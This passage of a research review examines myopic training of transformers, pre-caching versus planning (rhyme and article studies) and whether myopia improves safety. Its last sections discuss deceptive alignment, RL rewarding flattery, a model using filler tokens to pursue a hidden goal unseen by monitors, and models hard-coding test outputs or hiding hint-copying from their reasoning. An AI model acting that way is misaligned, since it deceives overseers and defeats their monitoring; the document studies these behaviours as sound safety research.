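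An extra prediction path can help even when the original path still both predicts the next token and prepares for later ones. *Decode-Branch Transformers* (Liu, Wang and Zhao, 2026) added a second path that reads the first path's keys and values but stores none of its own. The first path still predicts the next token, and its probabilities make up at least half of the final mixture. The design nevertheless lowered the loss for the same number of training tokens. *Efficient Pretraining Length Scaling* (2025) had already used extra slots whose keys and values the model discards, but to add computation rather than to separate the two jobs.

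*Almost Free State Prediction Separation* (2026) goes further than SPS, with predict slots that store nothing for later positions. In the rerun by *Which State Should Prediction Read?*, this version had a loss of 2.826, compared with 2.807 for SPS and 2.851 for the standard transformer. It uses about a fifth less computation than SPS, so its higher loss than SPS doesn't show that the 64-position window helps.

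### The cost in training compute

SPS needs 1.72 times as much computation per token as a standard transformer at the smallest model size and 1.97 times as much at the largest. Generating text was only 5 to 10 percent slower, because hardware can process a token and its predict slot together, and it used almost no extra memory.

A developer with a fixed training budget could instead use the extra computation for a larger standard model or more text. Monea and colleagues compared the best model of each kind at several budgets. The standard transformer led by 0.045 nats at the smallest budget, but its lead shrank as budgets grew. SPS overtook it at about 2 × 10²⁰ operations and led by 0.020 nats at the largest budget.

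A standard model needed 2.6 times as many training tokens to reach the same loss as a 1.68B SPS model of the same size. SPS uses more computation per token, but it still needed about a quarter less computation in total to reach that loss.

### The future-loss gradient by distance

To see where the training signal goes, Monea and colleagues measured how strongly a loss *k* positions later affects the computation at a given slot:

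r(k) = size of the gradient from the loss k positions later / size of the gradient from the current loss.

Both gradients are taken with respect to the copy of the weights at that position. A ratio of 0.1 at k = 20 would mean that the gradient from the loss 20 positions later is one tenth as large as the gradient from the current loss. The ratio is averaged over 8,000 examples, for distances of up to 512 positions.

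SPS had a higher ratio at token slots than the standard transformer at every distance, and a lower ratio at predict slots. Delayed State also had low ratios at predict slots. Its ratio at token slots fell below that of SPS beyond 64 positions, where the gradient can reach token slots only indirectly.

The measurement confirms that in SPS the current-loss and future-loss gradients go largely to different places, but a higher ratio doesn't necessarily mean a larger future-loss gradient. In SPS, the current loss reaches a token only through attention, which may shrink the current-loss gradient in the denominator. A low ratio also doesn't show that a slot matters little to later positions. The predict slots in Delayed State hold all of its long-term memory, yet their ratios are low, presumably because the current loss acts on them directly.

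The ratio also leaves out the direction of the gradients, which determines whether the signals conflict. The gradients (3, 0) and (0, 2) from the earlier example change different weights and don't interfere. If the second were (−2, 0), the ratio would still be 2/3, but the two gradients would pull the same weight in opposite directions. Measuring the angle between the two gradients in a standard transformer would be a more direct test of the hypothesis.

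### Removing the older stored states

Monea and colleagues also tested how much trained models rely on their long-term memory. They limited this memory to the most recent 64 positions and measured the increase in loss over the first 2,048 positions of 8,000 documents. The increase was 1.4 to 2.2 times as large in SPS as in Delayed State, depending on model size. Late in the documents, the ratio was about 2.0 for the smallest model and 1.3 for the largest.

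SPS therefore relies more on what it stored long ago, as expected if its tokens specialize in storage. But the size of this effect is uncertain, because *Which State Should Prediction Read?* found large differences between seeds in a similar test. It limited only the predict slots to the 64 most recent tokens, and the loss rose by 0.55 and 1.09 nats in two SPS models that differed only in their seed. The seed alone can thus change the effect by a factor of two, and Monea and colleagues tested one model of each kind per model size. Their result is stronger evidence for the direction of the effect, which was the same at all five model sizes, than for its magnitude.

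### Separating the jobs without extra computation

*Which State Should Prediction Read?* removed the difference in computation by dividing 12 layers into two groups of six. The first group processes the tokens and stores information. The second starts from its own vector at each position, reads what the first group stored, and makes the prediction. The groups have separate weights, and together they use as much computation and have as many layer weights as a standard 12-layer transformer.

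| Model | Loss (nats) |
|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 2.865 |
| Separate groups, reading the storage layer at the same depth | 2.838 |
| Separate groups, reading the last storage layer | 2.801 |

So separation can lower the loss by 0.027 nats without extra computation, and by more when the prediction layers read the last storage layer. But compared with a standard transformer, these models also change which layers can read which hidden states, and that may explain part of the gain.

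Another comparison kept the reading pattern fixed. In one model, the prediction layers continued from the last hidden state of the storage layers, so the same running vector was used first for storage and then for prediction. Its loss was 2.826. A model with the same total number of parameters, whose prediction layers started from a fresh vector, had a loss of 2.805. The 0.021-nat difference is close to the gain from separation that Monea and colleagues found, although it comes from one run of each model.

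A third model put a stop-gradient on the vector that passed from the storage layers to the prediction layers, so prediction losses could train the storage layers only through attention. If the direct signal from the current prediction were seriously damaging the stored information, blocking it should have lowered the loss. The loss instead rose from 2.826 to 2.846, so in this single run the direct signal helped more than it hurt. It may still have done some damage, because blocking it also left the prediction layers without a starting vector trained for their use, which could have outweighed any benefit.

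Linear probes give better evidence that predicting now and preparing for later favor different content. In the separated models and SPS, probes for the next token had losses of 4.8 to 5.4 nats at the last storage layer and 3.5 to 3.7 at the last prediction layer. A simple table of word pairs has a loss of 5.24 nats. When the storage layers don't have to make the prediction, their last hidden state contains little information about the next token beyond what the current token provides.

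A standard transformer may avoid much of the conflict by predicting the next token and storing information for later ones at different depths. Information about the previous token fades only in the last two layers, and losing it in the last layer doesn't affect later positions, since they can't attend to that layer's output.

### Two estimates of about 0.02 nats

The gain from separation happens to match GPT-2's local myopia bonus of 0.02 nats, which is how much current predictions improved when a second network made them without having to prepare for later positions. But the two numbers measure different things. The local bonus leaves the stored past unchanged, so it counts only the improvement in prediction when the network no longer has to store information for later. In SPS, the stored states also no longer have to serve the current prediction, so its gain includes any benefit from better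 stored states.

The second network in the GPT-2 experiment also had its own weights, so it could specialize completely in the current prediction. SPS uses the same weights to predict the current token and prepare for later ones, so any competition over weights remains. The GPT-2 models trained on 64-token passages and far less text, while the SPS models trained on sequences of 4,096 tokens. Given these differences, there is no reason to expect the two estimates to agree exactly, and adding them together would be meaningless.

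Both estimates are imperfect. The GPT-2 network had the advantage of reading fully trained hidden states from the start, and the control in the SPS comparison had a handicap in its first layer. But both estimates are small and positive, and the comparison between fresh and continued vectors gives a similar figure, so the most plausible explanation is a small but real conflict between predicting now and preparing for later.

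A conflict of 0.02 nats would raise perplexity by about 2 percent. That is roughly a quarter of the improvement Monea and colleagues got from doubling a standard model from 831 million to 1.68 billion parameters. Myopic training raised GPT-2's loss by much more, 0.12 nats, so preparing for later tokens can be worthwhile even if it makes the current prediction slightly worse.

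## What the results show about planning ahead

The myopia gap measures how much a model's predictions depend on the future-loss gradient. Although the title of Wu and colleagues' paper mentions planning, the gap doesn't measure planning in the everyday sense of choosing a later word first and then picking earlier words that lead to it. A model can plan in this sense without the future-loss gradient, and its predictions can depend on the gradient even if it doesn't plan.

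### Pre-caching, look-ahead and planning

Discussions of whether language models think ahead often mix up planning with pre-caching and look-ahead, which require different evidence. Pre-caching concerns what training rewarded the model for computing at a position, and gradients and myopic training provide evidence about it. Look-ahead concerns what can be predicted from a hidden state, which researchers can test with probes. Planning concerns what causes the model's output, so to show it, researchers have to change something inside the model and observe what it writes.

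*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) splits planning into two conditions. In forward planning, an internal representation of a later word causes the model to produce that word. In backward planning, the same representation also causes the model to produce earlier words that prepare for the later one. For example, a model reading "The capital of Texas" may already represent "Austin", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" two words later. This would be forward planning without backward planning, because the next word is "is" whether or not the model has worked out the capital. Below, "planning" alone means that both conditions hold.

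| Example | Pre-caching | Look-ahead | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storing sin(10x) for a later sum | Yes | Hardly any | No |
| "Pie" readable at "best", because it often follows "apple" | No | Yes | No |
| "Austin" represented at "Texas" | Possibly | Yes | Forward only |
| "An" chosen because "accountant" is coming | Not needed | Yes | Yes |
| A rhyme chosen at the line break, and the line written toward it | Possibly | Yes | Yes |

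The sine in the first row is one of ten terms in a later output, so the model stores part of that output without predicting any token.

Early studies mostly showed look-ahead, meaning that a model's activations carry information about later tokens, rather than planning. Hanna and Ameisen note that Pal and colleagues did not call their 2023 *Future Lens* results planning. Hanna and Ameisen add that a probe could predict many future tokens of a model that only writes the series 0, 2, 4, 6, ..., although continuing that series takes no planning. In Gemma 2, the features that carry information about later tokens also tend to be the ones that matter most for the next token.

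### Choosing between "a" and "an"

After "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to predict "a" or "an" before it predicts the noun. The right article depends on the noun, so anticipating "accountant" lowers the loss on the article.

Suppose that "an" is correct 15 percent of the time. A model that predicts the article from this frequency alone has a loss of 1.90 nats when the article is "an" and 0.16 when it is "a", or 0.42 on average. A model that always anticipated the noun could bring this close to zero. The whole reduction in loss occurs at the position where the model works out the noun, so the own-loss gradient is enough to train the computation, even in a myopic model. A researcher who studied Anthropic's model Claude makes the same point in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, using the example of "An astronomer" as the answer to a question about who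 studies the stars.

The same reasoning applies beyond articles. Pretraining text is already written, often by people who planned ahead. If a poet wrote "like a" because the line was going to end in "rabbit", a model predicting "like" does better if it anticipates "rabbit". Whenever a later word affects the next one, the model's loss on that next word rewards anticipating the later word. The gradient from later-token losses is needed, at most, to explain why a model would work out the later word *before* it affects the next word, and circuit sharing may explain that instead.

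For each case of apparent planning, it matters how early information about the later word appears in the hidden states, and whether that information already helps predict the next token at that position.

### From a small gap to little planning

It is tempting to conclude from GPT-2's myopia gap of only 0.12 nats that language models plan little. This inference needs several premises.

A small average gap in loss between ordinary and myopic training can hide a large effect on a few tokens. For example, planning might matter for only one token in 500, such as the rhymes in a collection that contains some poetry. If the probability of the correct word on those tokens fell from 0.5 to 0.05 without planning, their loss would rise by 2.3 nats. The average loss would rise by less than 0.005, which is no more than a change of random seed can cause, so a model could lose its ability to plan rhymes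 without a visible change in the gap.

The next step in the inference is to draw a conclusion about one particular model from a comparison of the best models of two kinds. Wu and colleagues themselves warn against this, since a standard model may rely on pre-caching even when the gap between the best models is small.

The result also has to carry over from GPT-2 small to other models and texts. Planning seems to depend on model size. In the experiments of Hanna and Ameisen described below, models five to fourteen times as large as GPT-2 small always chose "a" over "an", even before "accountant". GPT-2 small may therefore have done little planning for myopic training to remove. The 64-token limit matters less for rhyme, because a couplet fits easily within it, but passages collected for a search engine probably contain few couplets.

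Finally, the inference wrongly assumes that planning requires pre-caching. The choice between "a" and "an" depends on the word that follows, so anticipating that word helps a model predict the article itself. Even a gap of zero would be compatible with a model that anticipates later words and fits earlier ones to them, as long as each anticipation improves the next-token prediction the model is making at that point.

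A large measured gap doesn't show that a model plans ahead either, since the sine-sum task had one but involved no planning of later words. Evidence about planning has to come from looking inside models that might do it.

### Articles and verbs

Hanna and Ameisen tested the choice between "a" and "an" in Qwen-3, a family of open models, at five sizes from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters always predicted "a". The largest chose "an" in more than 80 percent of the cases that required it, and those in between improved steadily with size.

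To find the cause, the researchers used transcoders, auxiliary networks that imitate a model's feed-forward layers using features that are easier to interpret. In the 14-billion-parameter model, features for "accountant" were active at "is", just before the article, and strengthened other features that promote "an". Setting the noun features to zero made the model worse at choosing "an", and multiplying them by five where a model had failed improved its choice considerably. Neither change had much effect when the correct article was "a", which the models favor anyway.

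The noun feature might instead raise the article's probability directly, because the vector for "accountant" happens to resemble the one for "an". Hanna and Ameisen tested this by changing the noun features while freezing all the others. The effect became much weaker, so most of it must pass through the features that promote the article.

The models behaved similarly on verbs. In "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", the next word should be "is" because the number that follows is 1. Models below 14 billion parameters could calculate the number but did not match the verb to it, and wrote phrases like "there are 1 dog".

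None of this requires the future-loss gradient, because the noun features are active at the position that predicts the article, and the loss there directly reinforces them. But Hanna and Ameisen suggest that the pressure to plan is weak in pretraining, because the text supplies the correct article even when the model would have chosen the wrong one. They expect more pressure in reinforcement learning, where a model continues from its own output.

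Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, found that steering toward a noun affected the choice of article in all 23 models they tested, which ranged from 1 to 32 billion parameters. Steering means adding a vector to a hidden state while the model runs. They averaged hidden states over questions whose answer was one noun, such as "eye", did the same for another, such as "heart", and used the difference as the vector. Adding it at a single position near the end of a question changed how often the model answered "heart" and shifted the choice of article toward "a".

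Maar and colleagues' result is consistent with the failures of the small Qwen models. Hanna and Ameisen measured whether a model chose the right article unaided, while Maar and colleagues measured whether steering it toward another noun changed how often it chose each article. Maar and colleagues also selected the layer and position where steering worked best. A weak connection from noun to article could produce a change under steering and still be too weak to overcome the model's general tendency to choose "a".

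The steered position comes before the answer begins, sometimes several tokens before the article. This looks more like pre-caching than the "accountant" features do. But circuit sharing could also explain it, as it could with filler tokens, if training on each position's own loss has already led the model to retrieve answers at the ends of questions.

### Writing toward a rhyme

Rhyme makes it possible to study planning over a longer range. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

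Using a transcoder with 30 million features, the researchers found that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model began the second line. They had expected the model to improvise, choosing a rhyme only when it reached the last word. The "rabbit" features also contributed to the choice of "like", through features for comparisons. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a different line, which ended in "habit".

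In a broader test, the researchers strengthened the feature for either "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 random poems. The model ended its line with the chosen word 70 percent of the time, usually after rewriting the rest of the line to fit. For example, a line about moonlight became one about a meadow when the word was "green". In one published example, the "rabbit" feature produced a line ending in "hare", so the feature seems to represent the word's meaning as well as the word itself.

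This is good causal evidence for both forward and backward planning in one model. It is less clear how common such planning is. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, and they don't know whether the model had no plan in the others or their transcoder missed it. They also say that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that their published cases are successes.

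*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) reports that Gemma-2-2B, a model with about two billion parameters, improvised when writing a couplet that Claude had planned ahead for, and still produced a valid poem. On programming tasks, Gemma-2-2B sometimes planned and sometimes improvised, with no clear pattern. In some cases it planned toward a wrong answer.

Hanna and Ameisen had the Qwen-3 models complete 985 couplets. The largest produced a full rhyme about 60 percent of the time. It typically began the second line with little preparation. Near the end of that line, features that detect an approaching line ending caused the model to attend to the end of the first line and retrieve the rhyming sound.

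They then replaced the rhyme features at the end of the first line with those for a different rhyme. The larger models switched to the new rhyme in about 40 percent of cases, which is evidence of forward planning. To test backward planning, they removed the last word from both the original second line and the new one, and steered the model toward the new rhyme in each. If the model had written the new line to suit the new rhyme, it should have found a rhyming word more easily for that line. It was about equally successful with both lines.

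Maar and colleagues reached a more positive conclusion with a different test. They took second lines that a model had written, removed the first line and the last word, and had the model fill in the ending. For example, they tested whether a model given only "And stood for years, enduring every" would still write "trick", which had rhymed with "brick" in the removed line. All 23 models restored the rhyme more often than chance. When Maar and colleagues had steered a model toward another rhyme while it was writing the line, it restored that rhyme about as often.

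Part of this could come from subject matter. A second line usually continues the topic of the first, and some topics favor particular words. Steering controls for the first line's topic by keeping that line the same, but the steering vector comes from lines that end in words like "pain" and "rain", so it may carry some of their meaning as well as their sound.

The two studies' results are easier to reconcile if most of the planning covers only the last few words. A phrase such as "every trick" makes its ending easier to guess, even if the model began the line without planning a rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen saw signs of this in the larger Qwen models. When they strengthened features for specific rhyming words while the model was continuing ordinary stories, it sometimes produced a whole phrase, such as "in the night", to fit the word in. In Gemma2 9B, Maar and colleagues found two attention heads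 that attend to the end of the first line throughout the second line, but usually affect the output only near the end of the second line. In four examples, changing just these heads reproduced 59 to 93 percent of the effect of steering.

Breadcrumbs are enough to explain this kind of planning. Just before "in the night", expecting "night" helps the model predict the next word, "in". The model can get the rhyming sound by attending to the last word of the first line, which is in its context under any training method. Claude's case is harder to explain this way because "rabbit" was active at the line break, where expecting "rabbit" would do little to help predict the next word, "His".

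### Where the model keeps the rhyme

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) studied three families of open models. They first used linear probes at the line break to predict the rhyming word that the model would write, on average eight tokens later. The probes worked well in the largest models of all three families, but in ordinary text, probes for the token eight places ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies.

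Ma and Rui then tested whether the models used this information. For example, they ran a model on a first line ending in "fright" and on the same line ending in "fear", then copied the hidden state at the line break from the "fear" run into the "fright" run. If the second line then rhymed with "fear", the model had relied on what it stored at the line break. The table shows how often the rhyme switched when they replaced the hidden states of every layer at one position.

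| Model | Replaced at the rhyme word | Replaced at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma-3-27B relied on the line break. Around layer 30 of its 62 layers, a few attention heads copy the rhyme from the last word to the line break, and later positions read it from there. Five heads accounted for about 90 percent of the effect that Ma and Rui got by replacing the full hidden state at the best single layer. The percentages come from only five pairs of first lines, with 20 samples for each, but the difference between 67 percent and almost nothing is too large to be due to chance.

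Llama-3.1-70B therefore has information about the upcoming rhyme at the line break but doesn't use it from that position. If replacing this information changes nothing later, then later losses can send almost no gradient back through it, at least in the finished model. Breadcrumbs or circuit sharing more likely explain why it is there.

In Gemma-3-27B and Claude 3.5 Haiku, gradients from later-token losses can reach the representation of the rhyme at the line break. In Haiku, steering toward another word worked only at that position. These two cases are the best candidates for pre-caching among the planning studies, because the rhyme probably helps very little in predicting the first word of the next line and a great deal in predicting the last.

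Even here, other explanations remain. Rhyme information could also be read at the line break in the smaller Gemma-3 models, but they didn't use it. A larger model may have learned to use information that was already present for another reason, which would make it a breadcrumb. In Claude, the weights that turn a rhyming sound into "rabbit" at the end of a line also operate at the line break, so circuit sharing could originally have activated the word there. However, Lindsey and colleagues found the planning features active only at the line break, and features that appeared by accident would more likely turn up at other positions in the second line as well.

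Claude's planning may come partly from training after pretraining, since a reward for finished text can favor planning directly. But later training can't be the whole explanation in general, because Maar and colleagues found signs of planning in models that had only been pretrained. Versions tuned to follow instructions did score higher. Line-break steering worked well in both the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B.

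### The horizon in written reasoning

Models that write out their reasoning before answering could in principle plan much further ahead, since the answer may come thousands of tokens later. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained probes on hidden states from points during the reasoning to predict the final answer, the upcoming tokens and the length of the reasoning. They tested 12 kinds of task on Qwen3-32B and on a smaller model that they had trained on those tasks with reinforcement learning.

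One task was parity, which asks whether a certain digit occurs an even or odd number of times in a list. The models went through the list digit by digit. For the smaller model, the probe gave the correct answer a probability of 0.51 after the second-to-last digit, which is about chance, and 0.97 after the last digit. For Qwen3-32B, the probabilities were 0.51 and 0.94.

Upcoming tokens were also hard to predict more than a short way ahead. In the smaller model, the probe's top five guesses included the correct token more than half the time for the next two tokens, and accuracy then declined. Accuracy stayed high for longer on tasks like parity, where the reasoning follows a fixed pattern. On common-sense and general-knowledge questions, the probe could often guess the answer near the start of the reasoning, but less accurately than the model could when it answered without reasoning.

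Xu and colleagues conclude that precise planning is short-range. Their probes were more powerful than linear ones, so their failure to find the answer early is more convincing. But the researchers only probed the hidden states and did not change them to see what the models would write. A probe for the answer can also fail early on even if the model has a plan for computing it. In the parity task, a model could keep an exact running count and have a plan to report it at the end, and a probe for the final answer would still do no better than chance until the last digit.

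Training a model to write its count after each digit doesn't require the future-loss gradient either, because each position's own next-token loss rewards keeping the count correct. When the steps are written out, predicting the next few tokens requires information that the model would otherwise have to pre-cache.

### Testing a myopic model for planning

All of these studies examined models trained with the future-loss gradient, so they can show that a model plans but not whether it needed that gradient to learn to plan. The direct test is to train two models from scratch on the same text, one myopically and one in the standard way, and then apply the same interventions to both.

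The training text should include many couplets so that both models learn to rhyme. A model of about a billion parameters might be large enough for the steering tests, since Maar and colleagues found effects at that size. Storage at the line break has so far appeared only in larger models, though training mostly on verse might produce it sooner. Continuing from a released model would take less compute, but the myopic version would start with what the model had already learned from standard training, as in the Pythia experiments.

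The myopic model will probably predict worse overall, so it should also be compared with an earlier checkpoint of the standard model that has the same loss. Otherwise, a general weakness could be mistaken for an inability to plan ahead.

If the own loss works as described above, the myopic model should still anticipate "accountant" when it chooses "an", and should still fit the last few words of a line to its rhyme by attending to the first line. It is unclear whether it would also store a rhyme at the line break and use it to shape the whole line, as Claude does. If it does, breadcrumbs or circuit sharing are sufficient to produce this behavior, and using separate weights for the two lines would help distinguish them. If it stores nothing at the line break but rhymes as well as the standard model of equal loss, the early choice of a rhyme in standard models is pre-caching.

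## Whether myopic training would make a model safer

AI safety researchers were interested in myopic systems before anyone had measured a myopia gap. Their main concern was deceptive alignment, in which a model with its own goals behaves well during training so that its developers won't change it, then pursues those goals once deployed. *Open Problems with Myopia* (2021), a forum post that Evan Hubinger coauthored, suggests viewing deception as giving up reward now for reward later. A system that gives no weight to later reward would seem to have no reason to do this. If its goal were to imitate a person, for example, it would never imitate badly now to make imitation easier later.

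Myopic training removes the gradient from later-token losses to earlier positions, but this makes a model myopic in only some senses of the word.

### Three meanings of "myopic"

The 2023 Alignment Forum post on how language models are and are not myopic distinguishes three properties. A model has cognitive myopia if none of its computation concerns the future. It has value myopia if its only goal is to make its next prediction accurate. It is consequence-blind if the effects of its outputs have no influence on which outputs it produces.

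Ordinary next-token prediction doesn't produce cognitive myopia. In chess, the post's example, finding the best move probably requires working out how the opponent will reply. Next-token prediction doesn't produce value myopia either, because later losses also train the hidden states at earlier positions. To enforce value myopia, the post proposes stop-gradients in the attention layers, which amounts to the myopic training that Wu and colleagues later formalized.

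The table shows which of these properties each kind of training favors:

| Property | Standard pretraining | Myopic pretraining | Reinforcement learning on the model's own text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not thinking about the future | No | No | No |
| Serving only the current prediction | No | Mostly | No |
| Ignoring the effects of outputs | Yes | Yes | No |

The two kinds of pretraining differ only in the middle row. Deception belongs in the last row, because a deceptive model would choose its outputs for their effect on its developers. Even standard pretraining on existing text doesn't reward choosing outputs that way.

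### The safety argument and its premises

The case for myopic training as a safety measure needs all of the following to be true:

1. Deceiving developers requires giving up something now for a later advantage.
2. A model trained only on its current predictions would never make that trade.
3. Removing the future-loss gradient leaves each position's computation serving only its own prediction.
4. Later training doesn't undo this.
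5. The model performs well enough that developers would use it.

A model can write deceptive text without sacrificing predictive accuracy. If it is continuing a fraudster's emails, the most accurate prediction may be another lie. The 2023 post similarly argues that a model predicting people who seek power will write power-seeking actions, which serve the simulated person and not the model. Myopia therefore removes at most the model's own motive to deceive. Harmful output can also come from the text the model imitates, which developers might address by choosing different text or a different prompt.

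Even a system that values only the present might not be safe. *Open Problems with Myopia* warns that such a system could still be deceptive in several ways. For example, an agent that can't tell which of many similar moments it is in might choose the action that works best across all of them.

*Open Problems with Myopia* also distinguishes myopic training from myopic cognition and says that the first might produce the second but is not sufficient for it. Two models could assign the same probabilities to every token even if one simply predicts text and the other predicts accurately because it expects developers to alter it if it doesn't. Their losses would be identical at every position, so training couldn't favor the first for having a lower loss. Training might still favor the first because it is simpler, but that would be just as true of standard training, so it is not a reason to cut the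 gradient.

Myopic training prevents a model from trading accuracy on the current prediction for accuracy on later ones. These predictions are all about words already in the text, and a model can divide its computation between them without preferring one state of the world to another, much as a program can store a result it will use later. A myopic model may well still learn to plan, because it has to anticipate later words when they affect the next one, but it gets no training signal for preparation that doesn't help the current prediction.

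A defender of myopic training could argue that this preparation is still worth preventing, because a deceptive model could use it to plan at positions where the text doesn't reveal the plan. This benefit is more plausible, but it concerns how easily people can see what a model is doing, not whether the model has a motive to deceive.

Myopic training doesn't fully confine each position to its own prediction, because all positions use the same weights (circuit sharing). Rofin and colleagues argue that a feature can't develop for later use under myopic training unless it helps predict the next token at some position. Working out what a character in a novel is hiding, for example, helps predict the dialogue. The same weights could then compute this at positions where the next word doesn't depend on it, and the model could learn to use the result at later positions.

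Separate weights for each position would prevent this, but would make the model much larger. GPT-2 small has about 85 million weights in its layers, so separate copies for 64 positions would need 5.4 billion, and copies for 4,096 positions would need about 350 billion. Each copy would also learn from only one position in each text.

**Later training.** Developers usually train a model further after pretraining. Since myopic training doesn't alter the forward pass, they could continue with ordinary attention simply by removing the stop-gradient, and later losses would again train earlier positions. They could also keep it, but in reinforcement learning that isn't enough. In its simplest form, reinforcement learning changes the weights in the direction

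R × Σₜ ∇ log p(token t | earlier tokens),

where R is the reward for the whole text. With the stop-gradient in place, each term trains only the computation at its own position. But R still multiplies every term, so an early token becomes more likely if the text that followed it earned a high reward. If the reward is a user's approval at the end of a conversation, the model could learn to open with flattery. It would then be choosing words for their effects even though no gradient ever passed from one position to another.

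To prevent this, training would have to credit each token only with an immediate reward. Many tasks have no such reward, because nobody can tell whether an answer is right until it is complete.

The myopia gap grew with model size in the Pythia experiment, although starting from standard checkpoints may have caused part of that trend. The 2023 post describes a similar trend in informal experiments at Conjecture, an AI safety company. The researchers trained four standard and four myopic transformers with 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters. The myopic models performed almost as well as the standard ones at the smallest size and fell further behind as size increased. Unlike Wu and colleagues, the Conjecture researchers tuned the training settings separately for each architecture, so the myopic models didn't have to use settings chosen for the standard ones. But the post gives no figures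 and cautions against treating the result as strong evidence.

Some developers are strengthening the signal that myopic training removes by adding losses for tokens further ahead. Monea and colleagues list several such methods, including one from the developers of DeepSeek-V3. A myopic model would have to compete with models trained this way. It might still be worth using for a narrow job, such as checking another model's output, if it were safer or easier to understand.

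### Whether a myopic model would be easier to understand

Wu and colleagues hypothesize, more modestly, that myopic transformers may have advantages for safety or interpretability, provided the myopia gap is small in practice. If everything a model computes at a position is there to predict the next token, a researcher who finds an unfamiliar feature knows its purpose. In a standard model, the same feature might help predict a token hundreds of positions later, or no token in that particular text.

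Circuit sharing weakens this inference, because even a myopic model may have a feature at a position where it has no use. A researcher also couldn't study each position in isolation, because later positions still attend to earlier hidden states. Explaining one prediction can therefore require tracing information back through several positions and layers.

A model without pre-caching may also have to solve a problem in a messier way. When the task was to sum ten sines, the standard model, which prepared for later tokens, was easier to understand than the myopic one. Linear probes could trace its method step by step, while the myopic model seemed to compute a crude version of all ten sines at once.

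The evidence from language models is limited. In the TinyStories models, myopic training did not make grammar easier to read with probes. But probes only test whether a known feature is present, not how hard it would be to explain what the whole network does.

Wu and colleagues also suggest that myopic models may be unable to compute at filler tokens, as their multiplication model was. This matters for anyone who monitors a model by reading its written reasoning. Baherwani and colleagues report that filler let Claude Opus 4.5 pursue a simple hidden goal alongside its main task. The filler was the same for every question, so a reader could not have learned anything about the goal from it. Myopic training would remove one incentive to use filler this way, but a large myopic model might still do so through circuit sharing.

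Another way to make preparation easier to study is to separate it from prediction, as *Which State Should Prediction Read?* did by using different layers for storage and prediction. In the storage layers, some attention heads recorded the previous token at each position, and heads in the prediction layers searched those records. Disabling the storage heads hurt predictions that depended on retrieving earlier text more than it hurt others. When the prediction layers all read the last storage layer, the design also lowered the loss at all four sizes tested, by 0.042 to 0.079 nats. The separation gives researchers a better idea of where to look for preparation, though it doesn't limit what a model prepares.

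### The nearest experiments

No published study appears to have tested a myopically trained language model for deception, so the safety claim is untested. The interpretability claim is nearly untested, since no study appears to have measured whether people can explain such a model's computations more easily. The closest experiments apply related methods to models that write out their reasoning.

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, used a selective stop-gradient during reinforcement learning to try to make a model's answer depend on its written reasoning instead of on a shortcut from the prompt. In one task, arithmetic problems came with a guess, attributed to a Stanford professor, that was right 75 percent of the time. A model could earn a good deal of reward by copying the guess without mentioning it. In another, a model could pass the visible tests for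 a piece of code by hard-coding the expected outputs while its reasoning described a real fix.

One of their four methods replaces each attention score z with

sg(G × z) + (1 − G) × z,

where G is 1 if an answer token is attending to a prompt token, and 0 otherwise. The answer can still read the prompt, but training can't directly strengthen that link. The other methods hide the prompt from the answer during updates, let only the reasoning positions train the weights, or disturb the prompt's hidden states. Jia and colleagues report that their methods made shortcuts and cheating more visible in the written reasoning and, in some settings, made models less likely to follow wrong hints.

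This is encouraging evidence that controlling gradients between positions can affect how openly a model reasons. It is weaker evidence about myopic training, because the selective cut still lets gradients flow from the answer to the hidden states of the reasoning. The model could learn to use those hidden states to carry the professor's guess to the answer without mentioning it in the reasoning. Full myopic training would block those gradients too. One of the four methods is also close to the opposite of myopic training, because it lets only the reasoning positions train the weights, which is meant to make their hidden states more useful to the answer.

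Karthik, Liza and colleagues, in *Architectures for Increased Externalisation of Reasoning*, tried to reduce hidden preparation by limiting computation. When the next token is easy to predict, a standard model can use its remaining layers to prepare for later ones. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 28 layers to stop early at such tokens. On 50 grade-school math problems, the model stopped early at 47 percent of tokens under a moderate setting and skipped 6.4 percent of the layers overall. GPT-5 rated the coherence of its output at 7.5 out of 10, compared with 8.9 for the original model. Under the most aggressive setting, the model skipped 22.4 percent of the layers, but coherence fell to 1.1.

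Stopping before the last layer doesn't block the future-loss gradient, so a model could still prepare for later tokens in the layers it uses. Karthik and colleagues had not yet tested whether the written reasoning determines the model's answers. They warn that the model might instead learn to write filler that looks like reasoning, because the extra tokens would give it more positions at which to compute.
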